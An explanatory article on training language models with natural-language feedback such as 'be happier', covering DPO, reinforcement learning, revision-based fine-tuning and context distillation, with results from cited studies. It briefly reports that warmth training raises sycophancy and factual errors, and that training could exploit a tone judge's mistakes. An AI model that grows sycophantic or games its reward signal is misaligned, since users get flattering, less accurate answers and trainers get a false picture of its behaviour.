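# Training language models with natural-language feedback such as "be happier" or "be sadder"

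## What it means to train a model on a sentence of feedback

A large language model is a program that continues text, and training adjusts the billions of numbers inside it that determine how the text continues. Training with natural-language feedback means using ordinary remarks, such as "be happier", "be sadder" or "the second paragraph drags", to guide that adjustment. A reader knows roughly how to act on such a remark, but a training procedure needs a quantity it can compute from the model's numbers and a direction in which to adjust each of them. The remark itself does not specify those directions. Researchers have addressed this problem in several ways, for instance by having a model rewrite its own answers or by turning the remark into a score.

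"Happier" here describes the tone of the model's output, whether or not the model feels anything. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) similarly defines a related trait, warmth, as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent.

### From probabilities to a weight update

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "so long and thanks for", in the example that Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use to introduce the idea, "all" might get 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write an answer, the program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product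 over its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi$ stands for the policy, which is the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers.

A loss is a number that gets smaller as the model comes closer to what the trainer wants. The most common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the desired token. If that probability is 0.02, the loss is about 3.9; if it is 0.03, the loss is about 3.5. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A weight update moves all the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, and training repeats this update many times.

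By itself, the sentence "be happier" defines only the loss for predicting that sentence, and lowering this loss makes the model more likely to write the words "be happier". Training the model to change the tone of its answers requires a loss that involves answers. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, says that feedback must be "optimizable", meaning that it can be restated as an optimization problem. There are three standard ways to do this.

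In supervised fine-tuning, the target is a finished answer. The trainer computes the loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, only on the tokens of the answer $y$, with the prompt $x$ as context. To train on "be happier" this way, someone must first write or generate the happier answers.

Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, a better one $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$. The older route fits a separate reward model to many such comparisons and then trains the policy to score well on it. What Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls direct alignment algorithms skip the reward model and take gradient steps on the pairs themselves. The method from which that class descends is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, write its loss for one pair as

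$$-\log \sigma\left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)} \right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the outset both fractions equal 1, the bracket is zero and the loss is $-\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, about 0.69. It falls as the cheerful answer gains on the glum one, relative to where each began. Only the gap counts, so the loss can fall even while both answers become less probable.

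In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of being given a target answer. A scorer assigns each answer a number called the reward, and training raises the expected reward. A common method is to sample several answers to one prompt and subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward. For an answer $y$ to prompt $x$, this difference is the advantage $A(y)$. The update follows $A(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which makes answers that score above the average more probable and those below it less probable. Trainers often add a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far the trained model's probability distribution is from the original's, to limit how much the model changes as it is trained for reward.

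These recipes have more in common than their names suggest. Each adds up gradients of log-probabilities of answers and puts a weight on every term. Fine-tuning gives each supplied answer a weight of one, DPO pushes the better answer up and the worse one down, and reinforcement learning weights by advantage. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, make one of these links exact: fine-tuning only on the revised answers that succeed is a special case of their reinforcement-learning objective, with rewards of 0 or 1 and no average to subtract. A sentence of feedback thus has to become answers, or weights on answers, or both. (Self-distillation goes further and turns it into a target probability for each token.)

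### Command, critique and verdict

People use "feedback" to mean several things, including verdicts, critiques and commands. Suppose a user writes that a flight is three hours late and asks for ways to pass the time. The model suggests a meal, a walk through the terminal and a book, then adds that the lounges charge for entry and are usually full. The user might reply "That was gloomy", which is a verdict that only grades the answer. "Good ideas, but ending on the full lounges spoils it" would be a critique, a comment on what is good or bad in this one answer. "Be happier" would be a command about future answers.

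A verdict is the easiest kind of feedback to train on because it can be replaced with a number. But the sign of that number depends on what the person giving the feedback wants. "That was cheerful" counts as +1 for someone who wants a happier model and as −1 for someone who wants a sadder one. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives "I'm so happy" as an example of a comment with no obvious score, since the user may be praising the answer or just having a good day.

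The critique is specific enough to improve the answer, either by dropping the sentence about the lounges or by moving it up. The natural approach is to revise the answer and train the model towards the revision. It is less clear how far the critique should apply to other replies. Nothing in it implies that the model should leave out bad news when replying to other people, and a trainer who turns it into a general rule is adding something the critique didn't say.

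A command such as "be happier" has the opposite problem, because it is meant to apply broadly but does not refer to any particular output. *Bridging the Gap* formally defines feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns a judgement, a ranking or a comment. Verdicts and critiques fit that definition, but "be happier" hardly does, since it would read the same whatever the model had written. Before anyone can compute a loss, someone has to choose prompts where the command should apply, obtain suitable answers to them, and decide where it should not apply. For example, they have to decide whether it should affect a reply to a bereaved user or a function that sorts a list. Stephan and colleagues work with commands such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", which specify more clearly where they apply. They call applying a command where it does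 not belong overgeneralization, and they found that merely putting the feedback in the prompt already produces it.

Real replies mix these kinds of feedback, so a system that trains on them needs a way to sort them. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model as a judge. The judge votes several times on whether the user's reply indicates success (+1), failure (−1) or neither (0), and the majority becomes the score. It also decides whether the reply contains a correction worth extracting, and if so condenses it into a short hint. "Thanks, looks good" yields only a score, while "You should have checked the file first" yields a score and a hint. This method separates grades from directions but not critiques from commands, and the remark about the file could be either. *OpenClaw-RL* treats it as a critique by attaching the hint to the prompt of the turn that went wrong.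 If the user meant it as a standing rule for all file work, the model would learn that rule only if the training generalized.

### Why a prompt is not training

Training a model on "be happier" means replacing its weights $\theta$ with new weights $\theta'$, so that $\pi_{\theta'}(y \mid x)$ is happier without the command in the prompt. Putting the command $z$ in the prompt often works with a capable model, but this replaces $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ with $\pi_\theta(y \mid z, x)$, which changes the context and leaves the weights the same. Jurafsky and Martin count this as a kind of learning, in-context learning, but point out that it vanishes when the conversation ends. A system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation, looks permanent only because the software sends it again each time.

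Stephan and colleagues note that when feedback is resent with every prompt, the prompts grow longer as feedback accumulates, which makes each answer more expensive, and it becomes harder to tell which remarks apply to the case at hand. But a developer can delete a line from a prompt in a second, whereas undoing a weight update means restoring a saved copy of the weights or training again.

Training a model with feedback in its context also doesn't guarantee that the effect will persist when the feedback is absent. Song and colleagues set up a two-turn exchange in which the model answers, receives a critique and answers again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the rewards from both turns improved the second answers but did little for the first. The model had become better at using a critique, which doesn't help a user who wants a good first answer. Their methods use the critique to change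 how the model responds to the original prompt alone, which they call internalizing the feedback.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) organizes its survey of the field by when language is used. Language can define a task before learning begins, guide a single episode while the model runs, or serve as a learning signal that changes the weights and therefore all later interactions. Because "be happier" can be used in any of these ways, the untrained model with that sentence in its prompt is a useful baseline for training, and it takes almost no work to set up. If a training method changes the tone less than the prompt does, its main advantage is that the change persists.

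### What a single number leaves out

Much of reinforcement learning requires feedback that is a number or can be converted into one. Luo and colleagues argue that this conversion loses information. A correct but wordy answer and a short one full of spelling mistakes might both score 0.8, although they need different corrections. They add that scores from different tasks rarely share a scale, because a high score is easier to earn on an easy sum than on a hard program, so a model trained on both receives an unbalanced signal. Scores for tone can lose information too, since a flat answer and one with a salesman's false cheer might both get 0.4 for happiness.

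A yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit per answer, and often less. If a model is cheerful one time in twenty and a scorer marks each answer as cheerful or not, the chance that all eight answers in a group receive the same mark is $0.95^8 + 0.05^8$, about 0.66. Every advantage in such a group is zero and the weights do not change, so about two thirds of the effort is wasted. Song and colleagues derive the general expression, $p^N + (1-p)^N$ for $N$ answers with success rate $p$, and show that the same problem occurs when nearly all the revised answers are right. A model given the words "be happier" does not have to find cheerfulness by chance. Song and colleagues therefore place text feedback between the bare reward and the full demonstration, since it contains more information than a reward and is easier to obtain than a demonstration.

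Tayal and colleagues order training methods by how much of the feedback text they keep in the training step. Feedback-conditioned modelling keeps the most, since the critique stays in the context while the model trains. Self-improvement comes next, using feedback to select which of the model's own answers to fine-tune on, then leaving the feedback out of the fine-tuning. Process supervision keeps only a score for each reasoning step. Preference shaping keeps the least, reducing the comparison of two answers to a single number.

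The ordering is useful, but it understates how much information the lowest level can carry when the feedback is a command. Stephan and colleagues produce the better answer in each pair by asking the model to revise its first attempt to follow the feedback. The label on each pair is only one bit, but if the command is "be happier", the two answers may differ in every cheerful phrase, and that difference conveys the content of the command by example.

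Numbers also have advantages over text. In Wang and colleagues' system, every scored turn yields a reward but only some yield a usable hint, so they train on both. Text can also mislead a model in ways a number cannot. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model that learns to act on full critiques may also learn to act on mistaken ones.

### Four questions for every method

Whatever route a trainer takes from the sentence to the weights, the same things need asking afterwards.

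1. Did the behaviour move in the commanded direction?
2. How far did it move?
3. On which prompts did it move?
4. What did the change cost in other abilities?

Testing whether a model changes in the requested direction requires a control, because fine-tuning on almost anything shifts a model's manner somewhat. A rise in cheerfulness after training on "be happier" could be a by-product of the data. The natural control is to train on "be sadder" with the same procedure. If that also makes the answers more cheerful, the sentence "be happier" did not cause the rise.

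Distance is hard to specify because "happier" doesn't say by how much. It is also relative to the current model, so after one successful round of training, the same feedback means happier still. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel et al., 2025) separates overshooting and undershooting along the requested direction from unrequested changes in other attributes of the text, and reports unrequested changes in every model family tested. An average over all prompts can hide the answer to the third question, about the bereaved user and the sorting function.

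The evidence for the fourth comes from the warmth study. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models on real conversations whose answers they had rewritten in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content. On questions of general knowledge, medicine and disinformation, the chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. Three of the models also went through the same training with cold rewrites, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning itself was probably not the cause. Scores on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model's score dropped on one test. The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports that giving two of the original models the same warmth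 instructions as a system prompt also raised errors, though by less and not on every task.

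## Training on answers revised to fit the feedback

A model that can follow feedback can also write answers for supervised fine-tuning. Someone comments on an answer, a model rewrites the answer to fit the comment, and the trainer fine-tunes a model on the rewrite. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) call this method Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*.

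### One answer through the loop

Suppose a user asks what to do with three kilos of tomatoes from the garden (the prompt $x$). The model gives a neutral first answer, $y_0$: "You can make sauce, roast them or dry them. Sauce keeps for about six months in the freezer."

A person then reads the answer and writes a comment $f$, in this case "be happier". The published version of ILF needs a new comment for every answer. A trainer who wants the same change in every answer can reuse one comment for all prompts, which saves nearly all of the human labour.

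Next a reviser, which may be the same model or another one, receives the question, the first answer and the comment, and writes several revisions. One opens with "Lucky you!" and keeps all the advice. Another only adds an exclamation mark. A third adds effusive praise of summer but leaves out the freezer, and a fourth includes the claim that sauce keeps "practically forever". The reviser may also copy the original answer unchanged, as sometimes happened in Scheurer and colleagues' experiments.

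To choose among the revisions, the trainer asks a language model whether each one incorporates the feedback, yes or no. If this selector gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the revision scores 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The trainer picks the revision with the highest score, say the "Lucky you!" version.

Finally, the trainer fine-tunes the original model with the question as input and the selected revision as target. This training example leaves out the first answer and the words "be happier", so the model can lower its loss only by making the cheerful reply more likely given the question alone. If the probability of opening with "Lucky you!" rises from 0.001 to 0.01, that opening's contribution to the loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6. After doing this for many prompts, the trainer can repeat the process with the updated model. Using "be sadder" with the same prompts, reviser and selector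 would produce the twin model that serves as a control.

### What the loop optimizes

Scheurer and colleagues derive the procedure from an ideal distribution over answers, in which better answers are exponentially more probable:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\beta R(x, y))$$

Here $R$ is a score for quality and $\beta$ sets how sharply the distribution favours high scores. The aim is to minimize the KL divergence from $p^*$ to the policy $\pi_\theta$, averaged over prompts. The only term of that divergence that depends on the weights is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on answers drawn from $p^*$.

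Nobody can draw answers from $p^*$ directly. The loop draws revisions from a different distribution $q$, the one that results from sampling an answer, commenting and revising. Importance sampling corrects for the difference by weighting each revision $y_1^i$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x \sum_i w_i \log \pi_\theta(y_1^i \mid x), \qquad w_i \propto \frac{p^*(y_1^i \mid x)}{q(y_1^i \mid x)}$$

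Computing $q$ would require summing over every possible first answer and comment, so the derivation treats $q$ as constant, on the grounds that good human comments make all the revisions about equally good. It then takes $\beta$ to infinity, which puts all the weight on the top-scoring revision $y_1^*$. The loss becomes $-\mathbb{E}_x \log \pi_\theta(y_1^* \mid x)$, which is supervised fine-tuning on that revision.

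Treating $q$ as constant is a strong assumption for tone. Suppose the reviser responds to "be happier" with exclamation marks nine times in ten and with warmer wording once. Proper weights would divide by those frequencies and cancel the bias. Without these weights, exclamation marks enter the training data about as often as the reviser writes them, unless the selector tends to reject them.

The same loop also has a reading as Bayesian inference. Let $I = 1$ mean that an answer is good by the commenter's standards. The model's current distribution is the prior, the chance that a given answer is good is the likelihood, and their product, once normalized, is the posterior. For "be happier", the posterior consists of the answers the model would normally give, reweighted towards the cheerful ones. ILF works on a lower bound for the log-probability of a good answer:

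$$\log p(I = 1 \mid x) \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, p(I = 1 \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

Commenting, revising and selecting raise the bound by improving $q$, and fine-tuning raises it by moving $\pi_\theta$ towards $q$. The two steps alternate, as in the expectation-maximization algorithm. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can also be interpreted as Bayesian inference, and Scheurer and colleagues use this to connect the two methods. The connection is looser in practice, because one revision chosen from five is a rough sample from a posterior and the final loss has no term keeping the model near its prior.

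### Summaries and programs, 2022 to 2024

The group's first version, from 2022, used 100 comments that the researchers wrote themselves. For the 2023 paper, they hired 31 annotators, who commented on 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts. Each comment named the summary's most important shortcoming. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 wrote the summaries, revised them and selected among the revisions. The researchers then fine-tuned the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because OpenAI's service did not allow the instruction-tuned version to be fine-tuned.

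Human judges compared each model's summaries with ones the annotators had written. They preferred the ILF model's summary 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model fine-tuned on the annotators' own summaries, 27.3% for one fine-tuned on the unrevised first drafts, and 22.5% for the instruction-tuned model without further training. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points. Training on the first drafts alone accounts for part of the gain, and the comments, revisions and selection together added four points. In a second round of judging, ILF and training on human summaries were about equal, at 36.0% and 35.4%.

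The ILF model improved with more comments. With only 100, its summaries beat human-written ones 19.6% of the time, which was no better than training on first drafts and worse than the instruction-tuned model without further training. The 2022 version had done better with the same number, perhaps because the researchers wrote those comments themselves and usually described what the summary should contain. Writing a comment took 183 seconds, almost as long as the 196 seconds needed to write a summary. Choosing the better of two summaries took 62 seconds, and a reward model trained on those choices was more effective than ILF. Using the reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries gave a win rate of 45.1% without any ILF. When the 64 summaries came from the ILF model, the win rate was 50.8%, about level with the human writers.

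In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) applied the loop to programs, where unit tests can replace the selector. They used CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, and Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 beginners' tasks. The model failed 321 of these tasks in all 30 attempts. For such tasks, contractors explained what was wrong with one of the model's programs and repaired it, which took 27 minutes and cost $23 on average.

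A second copy of the model learned from 44 of these human repairs how to revise programs. Given comments on 128 other failed tasks, it produced at least one working program for 61% of them, yielding 78 programs for fine-tuning the original model. Chen and colleagues count 122 comments in total, which excludes the 50 for which no revision passed the tests.

*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), the combined journal version, reports a rise from 22% to 36% in pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt. The 22% is the score after fine-tuning on MBPP's own solutions, which made the model worse. It scored 26% before fine-tuning, so the gain from ILF was 10 points. Fine-tuning on the contractors' repairs gave 33%, but with only 100 test tasks, a three-point difference is weak evidence that machine revisions are better. It is less clear why the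 official solutions did harm. Chen and colleagues found that the model assigned low probability to more of them than of the revisions, and suspect that revisions are easier to learn from because they resemble what the model already writes.

This is encouraging for tone, because a cheerful revision of the model's own answer about tomatoes is close to what the model would have said anyway. But neither experiment measured anything like an unwanted change in manner, and both used models that are now very old.

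### Revised answers inside reinforcement learning

ILF gives every chosen revision the same weight, whether it fixes a very bad answer or slightly improves a good one, and it doesn't train on the rejected revisions. Work from 2026 also trains on revisions, but gives each one a positive or negative weight depending on how well it scores.

Song and colleagues do this in RL from Text Feedback. Let $x'$ be the prompt together with the first answer and a critique of it. The model writes a revised answer $y_1$ from $x'$, and training changes the probability of that answer given $x$ alone. The objective to maximize is

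$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x')} \left[ \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x')} \, A(x, y_1) \right]$$

The method is called self-distillation because the model learns from its own revisions, though it trains on whole answers, each with a score, without a target probability for each token.

The fraction is an importance correction. If the model sampled the revision with probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x')$, this term cancels the sampling probability, and with the reward in place of $A$ the objective exactly equals the expected reward of first answers. But the fraction is a product over tokens. If each token of a 200-token revision is on average 10% less probable without the critique, the fraction is $0.9^{200}$, less than one in a billion. The revisions that differ most from the model's usual answers then have almost no effect on the update, while an occasional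 revision with a large fraction dominates it.

Song and colleagues tried the full correction and two ways of clipping it, but training was unstable, so they dropped the correction. Their update follows $A(x, y_1)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x)$, which is biased but much less noisy.

Song and colleagues use the average reward of the model's unaided first answers, rather than that of the revisions, as the baseline to subtract from each revision's reward, so the model still learns from a group in which every revision succeeds. If a happiness scorer gives the neutral first answers 0.3 on average and every revision 0.8, each revision has an advantage of 0.5 instead of zero. Without the importance correction, this amounts to ILF with an adjustable strength. The model imitates the revisions in proportion to how far they outscore its first answers, and this effect weakens as the first answers approach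 the revisions' scores. A revision that scores below the baseline gets a negative weight.

A second method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique of its answer, alongside reinforcement learning. In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the learner and a much larger Qwen3 model wrote the critiques. The table gives scores for first answers, written without any critique. GRPO is reinforcement learning that uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

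| Test | Untrained | GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles, share correct) | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| MATH500 (share correct) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| AIME 2024 (share correct) | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| LitBench (stories, scored 1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing, scored 1 to 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

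The two writing tests are the most similar to a command about tone, and self-distillation did best on both. However, the model was trained only on LitBench's stories. It gained 4.6 points on LitBench but only 1.0 on WritingBench, which covers more kinds of writing and used a different model as judge. Some of what it learned was probably specific to stories or to what the first judge scored highly.

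When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with only a statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect, self-distillation did worse on both tasks they tried, Knights and Knaves and mathematics. Adding ILF-style fine-tuning on the successful revisions also did worse than their weighted version. Feedback modelling would help little with "be happier", since a critique that never varies is trivial to predict.

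*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts first answers and revisions into one group and computes every advantage against the group's average. With first answers scoring around 0.3 and revisions around 0.8, the average is about 0.55, so training makes the cheerful revisions more probable and the neutral first answers less probable, both in response to the plain prompt. If the revisions are worse than the first answers, the effect reverses. A separate loss trains the model to make better use of feedback. Without this loss, the revisions' lead over first answers grew early in training and then declined.

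The tasks involve imitating people, such as by negotiating in character or choosing the reply that a specific person would send. Averaged over ten tasks, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.533 before training, 0.678 after GRPO and 0.726 after training on mixed groups. Training on mixed groups scored higher than GRPO on eight tasks and slightly lower on two, with about 100 test cases per task. In Sotopia, a test that uses role-played social encounters, GRPO had the side effect of making the model worse at keeping its character's secrets, and training with verbal feedback largely avoided this. The critiques covered each aspect of the behaviour separately, whereas GRPO used only one combined score. A trainer who wants happier answers that stay accurate could have the critic comment on both.

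*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback only on prompts where every attempt fails, because GRPO alone would learn nothing from them. A critic summarizes what went wrong, and the model tries again with that summary inside its reasoning. If some of the new attempts succeed, GRPO compares them with the failures. If all succeed, a pairwise loss much like DPO's contrasts them with the previous round's attempts. Unlike ILF's update, both of these keep the summary in the model's context, so answers written without it can improve only through generalization.

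Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,000 mathematics problems. With their method, it averaged 46.3% over eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, compared with 39.6% for GRPO, 38.8% for token-level self-distillation and 33.6% for fine-tuning on critique-revised answers. Song and colleagues' feedback modelling scored 39.1%, no better than GRPO, so its large lead on logic puzzles may not carry over to other models and tasks. The method also depends on a checker that can confirm success. Mathematics has one, but tone would need a classifier or a judge whose mistakes the training could exploit.

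### Weak points in the revisions

Fine-tuning on revisions can teach only what the reviser can write. In the code experiment, 39% of the commented tasks yielded no working program, so they added nothing to the training. The reviser also succeeded less often when comments covered more bugs. Before its special training, the code model used the comments, but not well. It repaired only 13.8% of failed tasks within ten attempts when it had the right comments, and 4.0% when Chen and colleagues shuffled the comments among programs.

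The source of the comments mattered too. When an InstructGPT model wrote both the comments and the revisions, the fine-tuned model scored 19% or 25%, depending on the number of examples in the prompt, compared with 26% before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues read a sample of 50 InstructGPT comments and found that 14% asked for no change, typically because they praised a broken program.

Current models can write a cheerful paragraph on request, so the ceiling is higher for "be happier" than it was for Python in 2023. But one round of ILF trains the model to imitate a reviser that is itself a model with the command in its prompt, so the trained model is unlikely to end up much happier than the prompted baseline. Further rounds might go beyond that baseline, but the evidence is mixed. Scheurer and colleagues compared three rounds of 100 comments with a single round of 300 and found no difference,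 with a win rate of 50.9%. Retraining from scratch on the revisions from all three rounds did better, at 55.6%, and they suspect that training in stages had made the model forget what it had learned earlier.

Selecting the best of several revisions is also unreliable. Scheurer and colleagues found that human judges preferred the selector's choice among five revisions to a random one 56% of the time. They preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time, probably because most of the annotators' comments were about missing information. Only 57% of the selected revisions dealt with the main point of the comment. Judging which revision is happier is easier, but a selector would probably favour the most effusive revision over the most suitable one. Reinforcement learning doesn't require picking a single revision, but whatever assigns the scores can have the same bias.

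The last problem is that revisers change things nobody mentioned. When Scheurer and colleagues told the model to improve its summaries without showing it any comment, judges preferred the results to the originals 59% of the time. This rose to 64% with the comment and 69% with both the comment and selection, so much of the improvement came from revising itself. In a cleaner test, they asked models to delete up to three given words from a sentence and leave the rest alone. The best model produced the right sentence 38.5% of the time, but its failures include leaving in words it should have deleted as well as changing words it should have left alone.

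The model can learn these extra changes. Scheurer and colleagues sampled text from their fine-tuned models without a prompt and measured its KL divergence from the original GPT-3. The divergence was 1.10 nats after training on revisions and 0.55 after training on human summaries, so ILF had shifted the model further even when it wasn't asked for a summary. Telling the reviser to preserve the content doesn't always prevent unwanted changes. The rewriting instructions in Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth study did this, and errors still rose.

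Two precautions follow from these experiments. Chen and colleagues asked contractors for the smallest repair that worked and discarded any that altered more than half the program, and a trainer could set a similar limit on cheerful rewrites. The trainer could also fine-tune another copy of the model on revisions made without any command. Changes that also appear in that copy come from revising and should not be attributed to "be happier".

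## Training a prompt such as "always be sad" into the weights

In context distillation, the trainer puts "always be sad" in the prompt of one copy of a model and trains another copy, without the prompt, to behave the same way. Revised answers usually also come from a model with the command in its prompt, but context distillation skips the drafts, revisions and selection and trains the second copy to match the prompted model directly.

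### Origins

Researchers at Anthropic introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which examined prompting as a simple way to make a language model behave like a helpful assistant. Context distillation trains on what the model does after reading the prompt. Fine-tuning on the prompt's text would have had a different effect. In their example, a model given a prompt that counts from 1 to 63 continues with 64, whereas a model trained on that text becomes more likely to write out the list from 1. Choi, Jo and colleagues had a more practical motive in *Fixed Input Parameterization for Efficient Prompting*, which was to avoid the computation and memory that a fixed prompt takes up on every request.

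*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) turned the idea into a general training method. The teacher and the student start with identical weights and differ only in the text they receive. In one experiment, an 11-billion-parameter model attempted ten language tasks without being told what the task was. It scored 9.0 on Rouge-L, which measures overlap with reference answers. With instructions and examples in the prompt, it scored 43.4. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without the instructions or examples, so training recovered about three quarters of the prompt's benefit.

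Snell and colleagues also tested prompts that explained why sample answers were right or wrong. The student tended to gain more on tasks where the explanations helped the teacher more (a correlation of 0.75). This is a reason to check that "always be sad" works as a prompt before training on it.

### The objective, one token at a time

Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, apply context distillation to personas, instructions and news headlines. Their first example is a prompt that makes the model always sad. They call the process baking. With $z$ for the prompt, $\theta$ for the original weights and $\theta'$ for the new ones, the aim is to minimize

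$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid z, x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over questions $x$. Computing this directly would require a sum over every possible answer. But the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum, and the divergence becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid z, x)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid z, x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

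The trainer samples answers from the prompted model. At each position in an answer, the prompted model and the model in training both receive the question and the answer so far, but only the prompted model receives the prompt. The loss compares their probabilities for the next token.

The questions need to be varied because the loss constrains the model only on the text that occurs in training. Variety also helps to limit the change. If the prompted model writes a sorting function just as it would without the prompt, the loss on that request keeps the trained model's code the same. If it adds a lament in the comments, the trained model learns to do that too. (Such spillover to unrelated prompts matters even more for methods that build preference pairs from a command.)

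Bhargava and colleagues train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) and leave the original weights fixed. The adapter adds the product $BA$ of two much thinner matrices to a large weight matrix $W$. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 numbers to train, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix.

An invented example shows how the loss works for one token. Suppose an answer so far reads "The weather this week is". The prompted model gives "dreary" a probability of 0.9 and the unprompted model gives it 0.2. Treating all other tokens as a single alternative, the divergence is

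$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.15 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37, and at 0.9 it is zero. The gradient with respect to the word's log-odds is the model's probability minus the target, so it goes from −0.7 to −0.4 to 0. Training slows as the model approaches the prompted model's level of gloom and has no reason to go further. A reward for sadness would keep pushing.

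Ordinary fine-tuning on answers from the prompted model has the same gradient on average. The gradient is −0.8 when the sampled word is "dreary", which happens nine times in ten, and +0.2 otherwise. The average is again −0.7, but individual updates are noisier. Snell and colleagues match probabilities to avoid this noise, though they approximate each distribution with 100 sampled tokens to save memory. Bhargava and colleagues tested how much of the distribution matters, using a prompt that tells the model to repeat the user's words in reverse order. For a training set of a given size, the baked model generalized only when the targets covered enough of the possible tokens.

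### The sadness experiment

Bhargava and colleagues tracked the negative sentiment of the model's answers while they trained the sad prompt into its weights. It rose smoothly from the unprompted model's level to the prompted model's. When they stopped training early, the "half-baked" model wrote moderately sad text. They did not train a second model on a happy prompt as a control, but a side effect of fine-tuning would be unlikely to raise negative sentiment to the same level as the prompt did.

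Bhargava and colleagues give one r² value in the text and a different one in the figure caption. r² measures how closely two sets of numbers track each other. They had posted no corrected version by June 2025, and the paper has at least one other error of this kind, a caption repeated under the wrong figure. Neither r² value is therefore reliable evidence of how closely the result matched the prompted model, but the direction of the change and the rough match do not depend on it.

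A half-baked model could reach the midpoint in average sentiment by writing every answer in a mildly sad tone, or by writing half of them in despair and the rest as before. Bhargava and colleagues report mildly sad answers, and contrast this with averaging the outputs of two models. If one model predicts "blue" and the other "red", averaging their probabilities gives each colour half the time. Half-baking doesn't work for every kind of prompt. In preliminary tests, models half-baked on a news item sometimes invented related facts.

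*To be or not to be?* (2023) describes another way to get a partial effect. The trainer fully distils the prompt into an adapter and then scales the adapter, as in $W + \alpha BA$ with $\alpha = 0.5$, for example. The trainer can change $\alpha$ later without retraining. But halving $\alpha$ may not halve the sadness, and neither may halving the training, so the trainer still has to measure the tone at several settings.

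### Comparing baked and prompted models

Models with instructions baked into their weights performed within 8% of models given the same instructions in the prompt. Bhargava and colleagues also baked in two headlines about Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, whom France arrested in August 2024 and released on bail. The original model scored 5% on 20 questions about these events. With the headline about the arrest, it scored 55% when the headline was baked in and 65% when it was in the prompt. With both headlines, it scored 77.5% when they were baked in and 80% when they were in the prompt.

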